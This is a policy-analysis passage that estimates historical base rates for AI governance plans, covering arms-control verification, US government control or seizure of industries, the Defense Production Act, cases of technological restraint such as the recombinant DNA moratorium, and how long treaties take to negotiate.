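
### From the record to a range

The table gives the chance that rival powers accept each kind of access, given that they have agreed to limit something. The ten caps between great powers are three naval agreements between the world wars, SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START.

| What the rivals accept | Record | Range |
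|---|---|---|
| Oversight of some kind, including self-reporting | Just over 60% of 128 agreements | 50–70% |
| Each other's inspectors at declared sites | 4 of 10 caps, and about a quarter of all agreements | 25–50% |
| An international body's inspectors at declared sites | 0 of 10 caps, and at most 21 of 128 agreements | 5–15% |
| Inspection of any suspicious site, with no right of refusal | At most 13 of 128 agreements, and no challenge inspection ever under the chemical weapons ban | 2–10% |
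| International ownership of the technology | 0 of 3 proposals | Below 5% |

The 5% in the third row comes from adding half a success and half a failure to the ten caps. The upper ends of the third and fourth rows are rounded from the most agreements that could contain such a clause, if no agreement had two. The lower end of the fourth is a judgement. Ownership should be less likely than the inspections it depends on, because an international owner would also have to search for secret plants. Adding half a success and half a failure to three failed proposals for ownership would therefore give too high a figure, 12.5%.

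The 40% for rivals' own inspectors averages two very different periods. None of the five caps signed before 1987 had on-site inspection, but four of the five signed since then did. The change came when Gorbachev decided that Soviet secrecy was doing more harm than good. For an agreement between the United States and China, the top of the range fits only if at least one of the two governments makes a similar change. While both are still trying to win, the bottom is a better guess.

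## How often have governments taken control of a new technology?

Private companies would have to carry out any promise the United States made to China about AI. Plans without a treaty often depend on companies' compliance too, because they ask Washington to merge the leading developers into one project or to decide which training runs may go ahead. People tend to call any of this nationalisation, but strictly the word means transferring a private firm or industry to state ownership. A government can also direct a firm by law or contract while the owners keep their shares, or it can pay for the work.

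Governments often have one of these forms of control without the others. The US government owned the Hanford plant that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but the chemical company DuPont ran it under contract. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy almost a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without taking a seat on the board, so it would own part of the company without directing it. A plan to move AI development into one secure project could work through contracts like DuPont's. A plan that depends on halting dangerous training runs requires the government to have the legal power to halt them, which owning shares may not provide. The forecaster should find the weakest form of control that would make the plan work and use the record of how often governments have taken that form.

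### Who controlled past inventions

A study on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, estimates how often the US government controlled important innovations. It uses cases from 1886 to 2023 collected by the researcher Bill Anderson-Samways, which total 27.5 under the study's weighting. They include general-purpose technologies such as the computer, ambitious goals that a scientific field set and reached, and technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses.

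The study counted the government as in control if it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. Regulation alone did not count as control. The study gave some innovations with several developers a fraction of a point.

| Innovations | Government-controlled | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 5.4 | 15.5 | 35% |
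| In other years | 2.3 | 12 | 19% |
| Cost equivalent to more than $1 billion today | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

The author measured costs relative to the size of the economy at the time. Because advanced AI will probably be expensive, the author also tried giving the costly cases triple weight. This moved the overall rate only to 31%.

With so few cases, the true overall rate could be from about 13% to 48%. The gap between expensive and cheap innovations is especially fragile, since coding just one of the three expensive cases the other way would have made the rates 25% and 24%. The wartime gap is larger and easier to explain, because many of the wartime projects had an explicit military purpose. But nearly all the wartime cases fall between 1914 and 1991, so other differences in those decades could also explain it.

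Contractors finished only 22% of the government-controlled innovations (1.67 of 7.71), but this figure depends on some debatable choices. The author treated the builders of ENIAC, an early computer, as academics working under a military contract, but treated the Manhattan Project's staff as government employees, even though DuPont ran its Hanford site and the University of California ran its Los Alamos laboratory. Counting the atomic bomb as contractors' work would raise the share to about a third.

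One commenter on the forum called the data sketchy. The study records the government as having no control over the aeroplane or the decoding of the human genome, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman worked for the government during the Second World War, and the government started, directed and largely paid for the Human Genome Project. The author replied that most of the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who credited the aeroplane to the Wright brothers, and that they were reasonable on average. The commenter answered that, by that logic, the government could never control AI either, because the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the government. The author responded that mixing early and late stages of development is defensible, because nobody knows whether the crucial step towards advanced AI will be a scientific breakthrough or a huge increase in scale.

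The commenter has the better argument for judging governance plans. Companies have already invented the basic technology, and the plans concern who controls the expensive versions that come next, so the wartime aircraft factories are a closer match than the Wright brothers' workshop. Recoding both the aeroplane and the genome as government-controlled would raise the overall rate to 35%.

A bigger problem is that the list includes inventions from other countries, which the US government could hardly have controlled. Including them is fine for predicting whether the US government will build advanced AI before anyone else does. But most governance plans start from the fact that American companies are in the lead, so the denominator should include only American inventions.

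### What the forecasters made of it

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, used that denominator in a forecasting workshop. Its report, *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop developing the system and acquires the finished model. The data covered 35 American innovations in five overlapping reference classes.

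| Reference class | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Projects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific goals | 63% |
| Technologies with peaceful and hostile uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Notable AI systems | 23% |

The organisers invited 26 people, and 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA or a national laboratory. They met online for three hours. After some training in forecasting, each participant privately estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that such a system was first built in the United States by the end of 2035. They then read each other's pseudonymous estimates and reasons, saw the historical data, argued, and made final estimates without having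 to reach a consensus.

The average was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. The forum study's figure is also 28%, but this is a coincidence because the two measure different things. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of an ideal forecaster with all the available information. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
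|---|---|
| A consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

Participants thought a consortium was most likely, mainly because the government would not have to pick a winner and could draw on the whole industry's expertise. Two of them doubted that fierce rivals could work together. Four thought government laboratories were too far behind in talent and computing power to catch up. Participants' arguments against nationalisation included hostile public opinion and lobbying, and the chance that employees would resign in protest. The strongest reason for expecting any government project was fear of China.

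Seeing the historical data led eight of the eleven participants to raise their estimates, but not by much. Their initial estimates explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. The final estimates stayed well below the historical record, which gives 59% when the organisers' statistical tool weights the five classes equally. Participants also put the chance of military or intelligence control over a government project at 46%, whereas the data suggest 77%, though the organisers had not yet analysed them on that point.

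The participants were probably right to stay below 59%. Governments have led most very expensive projects because nobody else could afford them, but technology companies already spend far more than 0.1% of American GDP on data centres. The 78% rate for very expensive projects is therefore a poor guide to AI, although participants who said which class had influenced them named that one most often. Past AI systems are a closer comparison, and their rate is 23%.

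For some plans, though, 34% is too low. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a powerful system after a company had built it, which would not count under the workshop's definition. But that may be soon enough for a plan that only needs the government to take charge before superintelligence.

### Taking over private industry

In most of the government-led cases, the government was involved from the start, but AI is already in private hands. None of the workshop's 35 innovations moved from a private laboratory to a government one partway through. Adding half a success and half a failure to that count gives an estimated rate of 1.4% for such transfers. To learn more about takeovers, a forecaster also has to look at older industries.

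| What the US government took | Circumstances | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Radio stations, 1917 | Entry into the First World War | Returned in 1920 |
| Railways, 1917 | Wartime congestion | Returned in 1920 |
| Telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | War and a threatened strike | Returned in 1919 |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | The bomb | Private reactors allowed from 1954, weapons still state-owned |
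| Steel mills, 1952 | A threatened strike during the Korean War | Returned after eight weeks |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgage companies), 2008 | Financial collapse | Still under government control in 2025 |
| AIG (insurer), 2008 | Financial collapse | Last shares sold in 2012 |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy | Last shares sold in 2013 |

These are the best-known cases, so they cannot show how often takeovers happen, but they show the circumstances in which these takeovers happened. The government took over these industries during a war, when the companies were failing, or, in the case of atomic energy, after it had built almost the whole industry itself. None of the eight was a peacetime takeover of a profitable private company.

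Six of the eight takeovers ended within five years. Radio is the most relevant of these, because it was then a new technology with obvious military uses. The Navy took over or closed almost every private station in the country, and after the war it asked to keep a permanent monopoly, but Congress refused. The railway unions wanted the government to buy the railways for good, and Congress refused that too.

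The steel case matters most for the law. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the mills so that a strike would not interrupt the supply of weapons. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress, and he gave the mills back. Presidents had seized dozens of mines, factories and railways during the Second World War, and soldiers once carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office. Presidents made no such seizures during the wars in Vietnam, the Gulf or Iraq, none of which involved mobilising the whole economy.

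Other democracies have been more willing to own new technologies in peacetime. Britain bought out its private telegraph companies in 1870, took over its main telephone company in 1912, and kept the telephones until 1984. France took over its telephones in 1889. In both countries the post office already had a monopoly on letters, so the telephone looked like an extension of an existing state service. France also nationalised five large industrial groups in 1982, including electronics makers, but began selling them back four years later.

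The broadest data come from developing countries, where the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 expropriations between 1960 and 1976, affecting about 1,500 foreign-owned firms in 76 countries. He estimated that this was roughly 5% of such firms, or about 0.3% a year. Expropriations peaked at 83 in 1975 and had almost stopped by the late 1980s. Governments mostly took oilfields, mines, banks and utilities. They were less interested in firms that depended on advanced technology from abroad, because a research laboratory, unlike an oil well, may stop producing when its owner leaves. This supports the concern some workshop participants had about AI researchers resigning.

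People still disagree about whether the US government should take control of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that calls for government control come with every technological revolution.

### What American law already allows

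The US government's main tool for directing industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the parts that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work when this is necessary for national defence. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers, among other things, voluntary agreements between the government and private firms.

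The original Act also let the president requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with controls on wages and prices. So the Act no longer authorises nationalisation.

Title I is also poorly suited to making AI safer, because it lets the president make companies produce things, and many governance plans need a power to make them stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A president might use this power to stop companies indirectly, by reserving computing power for a government project. That would amount to banning large training runs everywhere else without changing who owns any company. Whether this would work is contested, especially without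 the support of Congress or the courts. To control a material's general distribution, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers tell the government about their largest training runs and safety test results. Boak (2024) describes the start of this reporting in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Grantham-Philips (2026) notes in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised ethical concerns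 about unchecked government use of AI.

The Act works most smoothly as a source of money. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for it since the 2020 budget year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists recent uses, including $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. Since coal plants have qualified for this money, AI data centres probably would too.

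The US government has recently bought shares in companies, not just subsidized them. Press (2026) finds in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* that the Pentagon has never stated a legal basis for the stakes it has taken in important suppliers, and thinks the likely justifications fail. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wants to restrict these purchases and create a board to oversee them.

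A plan that relies on the Defense Production Act also has to allow for interruptions. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but Taxpayers for Common Sense counts two lapses in the past 40 years, of about ten months in 1990–91 and about a month in late 2025. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap budget bill moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in September. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four provisions that never expire. One covers the voluntary agreements, so AI companies could still use it to cooperate on safety if the rest of the Act lapsed.

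A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president who wanted to direct AI companies would then have to declare an emergency first, which presidents have often done.

Other laws go further in narrow circumstances. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. No court has decided whether this power covers an AI model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over communications facilities in wartime. Congress could also authorise the forced purchase of an AI company, but the Constitution requires fair compensation, and the leading developers are each worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

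No federal law gives an agency a general power to approve or stop the training of an AI system. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Americans need federal approval to fly a new type of airliner, broadcast on the radio, run a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug. They have never needed it to sell a new operating system or to start a website, a search engine or a social network. Four of these eight technologies therefore require approval, though a different list would give a different share.

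### A range for each form of control

The ranges below cover the next ten years and assume that American companies still lead. Except in the last row, they also assume no major war.

| Form of control | Record | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, large purchases or minority stakes | Routine under presidents of both parties | Above 95% |
| Legal power to block a training run or release | Approval required for 4 of 8 earlier technologies | 20–50% |
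| A government-led project run through contracts | 23% in the workshop, and 23–78% for government-led projects of all kinds | 15–40% |
| Forcing an unwilling company to build a system | 3% in the workshop | 2–10% |
| Majority ownership of a leading developer | 0 of 35 innovations, and 4% in the workshop | 1–5% |
| Temporary takeover during a war that mobilises the economy | Seizures of private industry in all 3 such wars since 1917 | 20–50% |

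The range for legal power starts well below the historical 50% because governments can be slow to pass such laws. For example, Congress did not require licences for aircraft until 1926, 23 years after the first flight. The estimate in the last row is also lower than its historical record, because presidents mostly seized railways, mines and factories that had stopped working or were about to. They would have less reason to seize an AI company eager for military contracts.

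If a plan needs the government to own a developer for ten years or more, the table's 1–5% chance falls to roughly 0.3–1.3%, because only two of the eight American takeovers lasted that long.

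## How often has a useful technology been held back?

A law that lets a government block a training run has no effect until the government uses it, and using it means giving up something valuable that a rival might build instead. Plans that rely on AI companies' restraint require the companies to make the same sacrifice voluntarily. The record of weapons bans is only partial evidence of how often this happens, because companies and consumers, as well as armies, want civilian products.

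### What counts as a temptation

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines a resisted temptation as a case in which a firm or government might have gained substantially from a technology but gave it up because it would harm others. A company that drops a product because it would lose money does not meet this definition.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and eleven that it hasn't, including genetically modified crops and fracking. One of the three is geoengineering, here meaning spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and be worth $1–10 trillion a year to the world by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, and a coastal city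 could protect itself as cheaply with sea walls, so few actors had much incentive to pursue it.

Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, have the same weakness. They might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) says the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance is uncertainty about who would have gained. The gains are clearer in the third case, nuclear power, at least in countries that closed working reactors.

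The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which need further investigation. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that history offers a surprising number of promising technologies that nobody built. People forget these more easily than the weapons that were built, so they probably underestimate how common restraint is. But governments and firms abandoned many of the 160 because of cost or infighting. The list also has no denominator, because nobody has counted the technologies that people tried and failed to hold back.

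### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working towards putting genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. A virologist objected in 1971 and Berg held off, but other scientists soon put less alarming genes into *E. coli*.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Berg and his colleagues conceded that there was little evidence of danger and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work.

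The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, and everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its version of the rules in July 1976. The NIH funded most of the research, so it could punish a laboratory by withholding money.

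The incentive to break the moratorium was mostly scientific at first, because few people had yet seen how much money the technique could make. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how restraint weakened as the profits came closer. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory kept working with the clones after it discovered the breach. Genentech stayed within the rules, which were aimed at natural DNA, by building its insulin gene artificially. The NIH began relaxing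 the rules in late 1978.

This case counts as a success if a plan needs a six-month pause in a few kinds of experiment, but as a failure if it needs a ten-year pause.

### Cloned and edited babies

Biologists later followed the same procedure for edits to human embryos that the resulting children would pass on. In 2015, as *Trust in Science* describes, informal talks led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to research embryo editing.

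The restraint on cloning people has lasted longer. Dozens of countries banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. But the incentive is small in both cases. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and few people want a cloned child. Most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened for it.

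### Nuclear power

Nuclear power offered large gains, and countries responded to it very differently. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its reactors by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided that year to close its reactors and shut the last in 2023.

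Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best-measured of these cases. AI Impacts cites an estimate by three economists that closing about half the reactors raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at about $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear reactors, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the country started building a reactor that was later finished. Korzekwa thinks this kind of restraint reinforces itself, because builders who complete fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply. Regulators also have a reason to be restrictive, because they get blamed when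 something they approve goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well.

Regulation explains only part of the American decline, though. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules, generating a fifth of the country's electricity with nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year, but using it instead of natural gas would save almost nothing.

Even long-standing restraint can weaken when the incentive to use a technology grows. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology firms are among the major backers of an American nuclear revival because they need power for data centres. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that the government is fast-tracking reactors at the expense of safety. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

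### Encryption

Until 1996, the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites these rules as a case of the state keeping a technology from the private sector. They are a poor precedent, because Americans could always use strong encryption at home and foreigners could get it too. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not cover books.

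In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, although American companies wanted to sell secure software worldwide and foreign competitors were free to do so. To comply, American browser makers gave overseas customers a version with short keys, and in 1995 a French student broke one of these keys in about a week. The government loosened its controls on commercial encryption in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000. The policy delayed good security for many ordinary users by several years, but anyone determined to get strong encryption still could.

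Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as the precedent for governing AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain, and contrasts technologies that depend on physical assets with those that don't. AI has features of both. A trained model is a file that people can copy as easily as PGP, but the data centre that trained it is a physical asset, more like a reactor.

### When scientists and firms govern themselves

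The recombinant DNA scientists acted before any government required it. To find out how common this is, Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, collected 20 possible examples by searching online, reading the literature and asking colleagues. Loke spent an hour or two on each and scored it on whether private actors led the effort, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it involved technology. Seven looked somewhat similar to AI, and six of those had enough documentation to study:

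- physicists withholding nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40
- the Asilomar conference
- biology journals considering limits on dangerous papers, 2001–11
- synthetic biologists discussing rules for their field in 2006
- companies that make DNA to order screening their customers, 2004–12
- nanotechnology firms drafting codes of conduct, 2004–07

Loke judged the physicists and Asilomar the most successful, and the synthetic biologists and nanotechnology firms unsuccessful. Success was associated with a visible danger, a small field, and support from prestigious scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals. The threat of government regulation usually helped too, though it played no part in the physicists' case. Support did not have to be unanimous, since Cohen, Boyer and James Watson all voted against the Asilomar recommendations after signing the 1974 letter.

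These findings are suggestive at best. The scores were quick and subjective, as Loke says, and with six cases and five factors almost any pattern could be chance. For an AI plan, the relevant success rate also depends on what the participants gave up. The physicists kept their results secret but carried on with the research, and some of them went on to build the bomb. The DNA companies kept selling DNA. Only the recombinant DNA scientists stopped the work itself, for seven months, so the success rate for that kind of restraint is one in six.

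AI meets some of the conditions that Loke found helpful. A few companies build the most advanced systems, much as four firms once controlled 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA. But large drug companies pressed the DNA firms to screen orders, and screening cost those firms far less than halting development would cost an AI company.

### High-value and low-value technologies

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that technologies useful across the whole economy always spread in the end. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that they can still be delayed for a long time, since the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727. Harrison also thinks such technologies are the wrong reference class, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas large companies are developing AI. Harrison's preferred cases include geoengineering,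 nuclear power and Europe's halt on genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. A reader of the paper objected that in none of these cases were companies ready to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying.

Sorting technologies by value gives a rough test of the objection. The table counts a technology as high-value if companies could together expect to earn billions of dollars a year from it. Geoengineering is low-value by this test because its gains would go mostly to countries, as avoided climate damage. Recombinant DNA counts as high-value because it later became the basis of a large biotechnology industry.

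| Technology | Value | Did the United States hold it back for ten years? | Did every capable country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | High | No | No |
| Nuclear power | High | Partly | No |
| Strong encryption | High | No | No |
| Genetically modified crops | High | No | No |
| Fracking | High | No | No |
| CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) | High | Yes | Yes, apart from illegal production |
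| Human cloning | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Editing embryos for pregnancy | Low | Yes | No |
| Geoengineering | Low | Yes, apart from tiny releases | Yes, apart from tiny releases |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Low | No | No |
| Nuclear explosions for construction | Low | Yes | Yes, since 1988 |

Of the 11 technologies, 4 (36%) were held back by every capable country. Among the high-value ones the rate is 1 in 6 (17%), and the one success, CFCs, is a weak precedent because chemical companies could sell substitutes. Without CFCs the record is 0 in 5, which becomes 8% after adding half a success and half a failure. A rate that pools cloning with nuclear power is therefore several times too high for a technology like AI.

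Even these rates are probably too high, because most of the 11 cases come from lists compiled to show that restraint is possible. Such lists tend to leave out cases where restraint failed, like test-tube babies, which some doctors and churches wanted to stop in the 1970s. The ranges below allow for this bias and apply only where a government or a leading group of developers makes a serious attempt at restraint.

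| What the plan needs | High-value technology | Low-value technology |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers delay the work for six months | 15–40% | 60–90% |
| The leading country holds it back for ten years | 5–25% | 50–80% |
| Every capable country holds it back for ten years | 1–10% | 30–60% |

AI belongs in the middle column, probably near the bottom of each range, because companies are already spending more on it than they ever spent on the other technologies in that group.

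A plan to delay one country's companies while they run safety tests can use the base rate in the first row, but a plan to prevent superintelligence altogether has to use the one in the last row. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds fewer reduces the risk in proportion. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by only some countries, as with nuclear power, would not be enough.

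## How fast have agreements been reached, and do disasters help?

A ban on superintelligence would do very little good if it took effect a year after someone built one. Most governance plans therefore have a deadline, even if unstated, and a deadline lowers the base rate.

The most careful estimate of how long a US-China agreement on AI would take comes from a report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. The agreement would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI that nobody controls. Inspectors and monitoring devices in the chips would check compliance, and members would keep AI chips from nonmembers. The author counts from a "risk awareness moment", when concern about extreme risks is high enough to make drastic measures possible.

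### Four years, give or take

The author began with five reference classes of past agreements and weighted them by relevance.

| Reference class | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 years |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 20% | 3.9 years |
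| Richer countries' inspection agreements with the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Agreements among many states since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| The same, but only security agreements that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

The weighted average is 4.5 years, but it falls to 3.3 without the third class, which covers countries that had already joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were settling the details of inspection, often in no hurry. The figures also cover different periods. The IAEA figure runs from joining the treaty until the inspection agreement took effect, while the last two run from the first written proposal to signature. Those two use data on 168 agreements from Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011).

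Like Flyvbjerg's records of building projects, every class leaves out the failures, so the 4.5 years says nothing about how often talks succeed.

The author used judgement to adjust this data-based starting point to a best guess of four years, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between two and eight. Fear should make leaders hurry, but AI is harder to verify than missiles, and leaders might stall while they learn more about the danger.

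The estimated chance of getting an agreement at all is entirely a judgement. The author assumed that the public and policy elites of both countries had become alarmed, and that at least ten people were working mainly on promoting the agreement. Under those assumptions, the author guessed a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would informally settle on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Multiplying these gives about 40%. The author had searched for data on how often proposed agreements get made, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published any.

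The report defines serious talks as ones that would eventually succeed if no catastrophe came first, so the 40% already includes success. That figure is near the top of the 15–45% range for rivals agreeing on any limit without a deadline, which is reasonable because the forecast assumes both governments are frightened.

The author assumed that negotiating time is roughly lognormal, so it is as likely to be less than half the best guess as more than double it. This assumption is enough to work out the effect of a deadline.

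| Years after the alarm | Chance of signature, if talks eventually succeed | Chance of signature overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 10 | 99% | 39% |

A three-year deadline cuts the chance from 40% to 10%. If the best guess were three years instead of four, the chance with that deadline would be 20%.

The alarm itself is harder to forecast. A follow-up post on the forum gave a 60% chance that American policy elites would reach a risk awareness moment by 2026. It is hard to tell whether that forecast came true, because the definition of such a moment depends on what governments would be willing to do, which nobody can observe until they do it.

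### Ways to go faster

Some agreements take less time to negotiate because of their design. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found, in a random sample of agreements on many subjects, that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. An expiry date could therefore probably speed up an AI treaty somewhat, but the parties would have to negotiate again a few years later.

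Who proposes the agreement may matter too. Simonelli found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. The organisations may not have caused the longer security talks, because governments may leave the hardest security problems to them.

Negotiators can also reach agreement faster by leaving out the difficult countries. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines took 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A US-China plan can't leave out either country.

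### Four agreements that followed a shock

| Agreement | Shock | Shock to signature | Work already under way | Signature to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 5 months | Voluntary guidelines from 1984–85 | 1 month |
| Partial test ban | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months | Talks since 1955 | 2 months |
| Montreal Protocol on CFCs | Ozone hole, May 1985 | 2 years 4 months | Research since 1974, framework treaty in March 1985 | 15 months |
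| Chemical Weapons Convention | Iraq's gas attack on Halabja, March 1988 | 4 years 10 months | Talks since 1968 | 4 years 3 months |

The four agreements took about two years on average from the shock, and about twelve from the start of the earlier work. The forum report gave a 70% chance that countries would put an AI agreement into force, or mostly follow it, within six months of signing. Two of these four agreements took effect within six months.

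Chernobyl is often cited as a disaster that produced a fast treaty. The IAEA's board decided on 21 May 1986 to have a text drafted, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and by 15 August had finished drafting two conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. But Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces the groundwork back to an IAEA assistance plan of 1959, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had helped write the guidelines behind the notification convention.

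The speed also reflects how little the conventions demanded. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, points out that neither deals with preventing accidents. Some members wanted binding safety standards and international reactor inspections, but many others, including the United States, objected that these would infringe their sovereignty and cost too much. Some countries also worried that the notification rules were loose enough to allow another delay like the one at Chernobyl. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on inspectors.

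The test ban was quick for a similar reason. The final talks in Moscow took 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, because the negotiators had left out underground tests, which avoided the dispute over inspections. A treaty covering underground tests was not signed until 1996, and the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that it had still not taken effect. That signature came 34 years after the missile crisis, which is the relevant timescale for a plan that needs rivals to stop testing altogether.

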